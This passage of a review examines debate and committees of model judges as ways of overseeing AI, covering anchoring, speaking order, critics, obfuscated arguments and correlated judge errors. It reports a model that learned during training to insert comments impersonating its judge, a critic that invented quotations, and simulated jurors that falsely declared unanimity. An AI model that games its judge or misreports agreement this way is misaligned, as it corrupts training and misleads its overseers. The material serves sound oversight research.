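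*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the judge could not see the source text, debate usually beat answering without help, but judges did better when they read the text themselves. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and Gemini Pro 1.5 became less accurate on text questions when it judged debates between copies of itself. Much of the gain in the reading test therefore probably came from debaters giving the judge facts it lacked, as in a hidden profile, rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

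Kenton and colleagues also studied debates in which one debater argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When that answer was wrong, judges noticed far more often in a debate than when a lone consultant defended it. Judges also rejected more right answers in debates, although catching wrong answers probably matters more for training a model.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can lead a judge to reconsider a question they have already settled, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read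 a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a consultant. The low starting point before debate exaggerates its benefit, since people who abandoned their first opinion and guessed would also have risen to 50%. The percentages imply about 92 participants, so the final score of 57.6% could have been above 50% by chance. But a second set of participants, who read debates before discussing them in groups, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. Together the two sets scored about 61%, clearly better than guessing. Debate seems to help people correct a prior belief, though by less than the 16 points in the first comparison.

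Model judges were less consistent. Carro and colleagues tested them with no assigned belief and with a prompt that assigned them a true or false belief. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate for three of the models.

| Judge | No assigned belief | False belief in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 17% → 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 13% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 4% → 20% |

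When the judges had no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant. These judges already knew most of the facts, so a debate could add little. When assigned a false belief, two of the three became even less accurate after reading both sides, as one would expect if they read the debate for support for that belief. But the prompt included instructions to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction, so the result is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks.

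### Speaking order and rhetoric

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with debates based on four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and named a culprit, with a small bonus for a right answer. They were right 63% of the time when the model accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

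This looks like strong anchoring on the first case, but the stories may also have differed in difficulty, and the speaking order never changed within a story. The side with the truth spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. In both pairs, people chose the first speaker's suspect about six times in ten. An order effect would explain this, but with only four stories, the harder ones could have ended up in the second pair by chance. Running the same stories with the speakers reversed would distinguish between these explanations.

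Liu and colleagues also rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, using anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The estimate for anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but its interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This may be because attention to evidence protects judges from being misled, or because better judges pay more attention to evidence.

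Other experiments differ on which position has the advantage. Carro and colleagues avoided turn-based debates because an earlier experiment of theirs, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), had suggested that a model judge favours the second speaker. In their 2024 tests, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and writing simultaneously, but their judges often preferred one position, more so in debates than in the other arrangements.

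A fixed correction cannot remove a bias whose direction varies. A developer can have the debaters write simultaneously and randomise whose argument appears first, so that the order does not consistently favour one side. Running the judge in both orders doubles the number of judge calls but shows which verdicts depend on the order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two responses reversed the judge's choice in 32% of cases for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and in 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax models.

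### When a critic makes the judge check less

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a format in which both debaters could miss the same flaw. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. They measured accuracy with a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

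The judge's score was 7 to 16 points higher in three of five model pairings when it heard the critic as well as the proposer. Most of the improvement came from recognising wrong solutions, which judges approved 7 to 10 points less often. The critic's mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong solutions, so shared blind spots did appear once the format allowed them.

In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and its presence made the judge check less. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20b and found that the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those given without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those given with one. A second opinion should prevent premature closure, but here the critic's opinion caused it. The judge treated that opinion as testimony to summarise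 instead of a claim to test.

The whole gain came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals had no measurable effect. Ferreira and colleagues had also found that nearly all the benefit of group debate came from the first exchange. Five pairings are too few to show whether a better critic or a more careful judge matters more, but a developer can test both before relying on this combination of critic and judge.

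### What happens when debaters train against the judge

Defenders of debate object that these experiments use models with no training in debate. Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and they expect its benefits to appear as the debaters learn. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this view so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In one version, the judge read only the model's solution. In the other, a second copy of the model first criticized the solution, and both copies learned from the verdict.

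Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, while the model's rewards rose and its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key.

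The critic was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. As expected of an assigned opponent, it rarely did so by late in training, because conceding earned it no reward. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers set a limit of at most 150 words and penalised longer critiques. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the first model reply restored much of the lost accuracy, so rebuttals may matter more in training than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest.

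Debate suits mathematics because a judge can check a disputed step. Kenton and colleagues accept that persuasive falsehoods may be much harder to detect in subjective questions, where developers most need help.

### Arguments too long to check

A debater can also mislead a careful judge with an argument that nobody can fully check. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater supports a false claim with a long chain of plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong. The honest debater may be sure that the chain contains an error but be unable to find it, and will then lose if the judge expects to see the error.

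Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks ten at random will miss the error 90% of the time. If the judge then accepts the argument, they have closed the question after a test that was unlikely to find the error. The honest debater also has to find the error, which may take far more computation than constructing the argument did.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes debate so that the honest side no longer has to locate the error in a flawed argument. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then dispute particular estimates, and the debate continues on a disputed claim until it reaches one simple enough to judge. The estimator can therefore express doubt about the whole argument while rating each step as likely.

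Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but the method's guarantee applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions barely change when the estimates change slightly. A long chain in which every step must hold is not stable. If 100 independent steps are each 99% likely, the conclusion is 37% likely, but if each is 99.9% likely, it is 90% likely. The two sides would have to settle differences of less than one percentage point per step to know whether to believe the conclusion.

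An argument isn't reliable just because the opponent has failed to find its flaw, which matters for a judge prone to deciding too early. Step-by-step debate still relies on the judge to assess the simple claims at the end correctly. Carro and colleagues cite an analysis by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) in which a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win this kind of debate.

### Committees of model judges

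A committee whose members read one another's verdicts has the problems of any group discussion, including conformity. Carro and colleagues observed this in panels of judges that read a debate, gave separate verdicts and then deliberated. Each panel consisted of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some prompted with a true belief and others with a false one. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges switched 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%. The accuracy of panels in which most judges started with the true belief fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during deliberation.

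When consensus was not required, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often (25.8%) than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs (17.7%). In panels of different models, minority judges who were right switched less often (18.7%) than those who were wrong (25.8%), and deliberation raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain these results. Deliberating after a debate did not improve the accuracy of human panels, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

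If members report in turn, the order matters too. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong agent influenced the majority answer more when it spoke before two weak agents than when it spoke after them, and the group was more accurate when the strong agent spoke first. Developers rarely know which judge is strongest on a given item, which is another reason to collect verdicts separately.

Separate verdicts add little if the judges make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 copies and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax copies. The effective-number formula implies that a jury of any size would be equivalent to at most about 1.1 independent judges for Qwen3 and 1.5 for MiniMax. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

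Another problem is that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, as Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. As models get stronger, their mistakes grow more alike, so a committee becomes more likely to approve a mistake because its members would have made it too.

Judges also tend to err towards approval. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models, 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models looked for solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Most of the remaining errors were also missed shortcuts, mainly on problems the judge could not have solved itself. Of 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. The published agreement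 score for Gemini and Claude implies that they disagreed on about 7% of solutions, so GPT-5.2's vote rarely decided the result.

A majority vote is only one way to combine verdicts. Suppose each of three judges catches a serious flaw 70% of the time and wrongly flags good work 10% of the time.

| Rule | Flaws caught | Good work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 70% | 10% |
| Two of three must flag | 78% | 3% |
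| Any one of three can flag | 97% | 27% |

These figures hold only if the judges make errors independently. If the judges always made the same errors, all three rules would catch 70%. A rule that lets any judge send work for further review takes more time, but it keeps the minority opinion that a majority vote discards. The rule makes sense when approving a dangerous flaw is much worse than reviewing good work twice.

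### A jury of twelve agents

In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) simulated the jury from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man of murder. Each agent received one juror's personality and the full case file, and in most runs the prompt also assigned that juror's first vote from the film. Ersoz ran GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout three times each under three conditions, for 18 runs in total.

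| Condition | Vote changes per run, GPT-4o | Vote changes per run, Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| First votes assigned | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No first vote assigned | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| First votes assigned, with an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Seventeen runs ended without a unanimous verdict, and the one exception was an acquittal by Llama agents that had no assigned first votes. Ersoz concludes that anchoring is the main reason these juries failed, and suggests that GPT-4o is more rigid because it was trained more heavily on human feedback.

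The experiment is too small and relies too much on role-play to establish either point. The prompts describe one juror as absolutely certain of the defendant's guilt and the dissenter as unshakeable, so agents that refused to move were partly playing their roles. Each run stopped after three consecutive unchanged votes, when each juror had spoken only about three to seven times on average. GPT-4o often changed its answers in Hao and colleagues' experiment, even without reading a peer's, so it is not generally rigid. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

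Unlike the panels that agreed too easily, the jurors in this simulation mostly kept their positions, and the group could not reach agreement. Some Llama agents responded by falsely announcing that the jury was unanimous and writing an ending to the scene. A system that checks for agreement by reading the discussion could accept such an announcement, so it should count the votes itself.

### What carries over from diagnosis and question answering

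The findings on shared errors and on evidence selected by someone else apply to both debate and committees. An insistent patient's bias reduced o1-mini's accuracy more when it read another model's interview with the patient than when it asked the questions itself. A debate judge is in a similar position, since it usually sees only what the debaters choose to show. Defenders of debate can reply that the patient had no opponent, whereas each debater has a reason to reveal what the other left out. That reply holds as long as one of the debaters knows about the missing evidence.

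Conformity rates from group discussions are a poor guide to how a judge will treat debaters, because agents in a discussion usually read their peers' answers as advice, while a debate judge knows that each side is arguing to win. The rates apply much more directly to committees that deliberate.

The recovery and corruption rates do not carry over to oversight either. They count every error equally, although approving sabotaged code is far worse than sending sound code back for another review. They also come from fixed questions, whereas a model in training adapts to its judge, as the impersonated verdicts in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment show. Even if a judge or committee does well on a fixed test, it may do much worse once a model has learned what it tends to miss.

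Defenders of debate can reply that an opponent in training also adapts, while a fixed committee does not. Those who favor committees can reply that most of the failures above came from letting members talk to each other, and that collecting separate verdicts from different models avoids these failures with little extra effort. Neither reply addresses a flaw that every model involved overlooks. To find one, a critic or committee member would need something the others lack, such as the ability to run the code or look up the original source.
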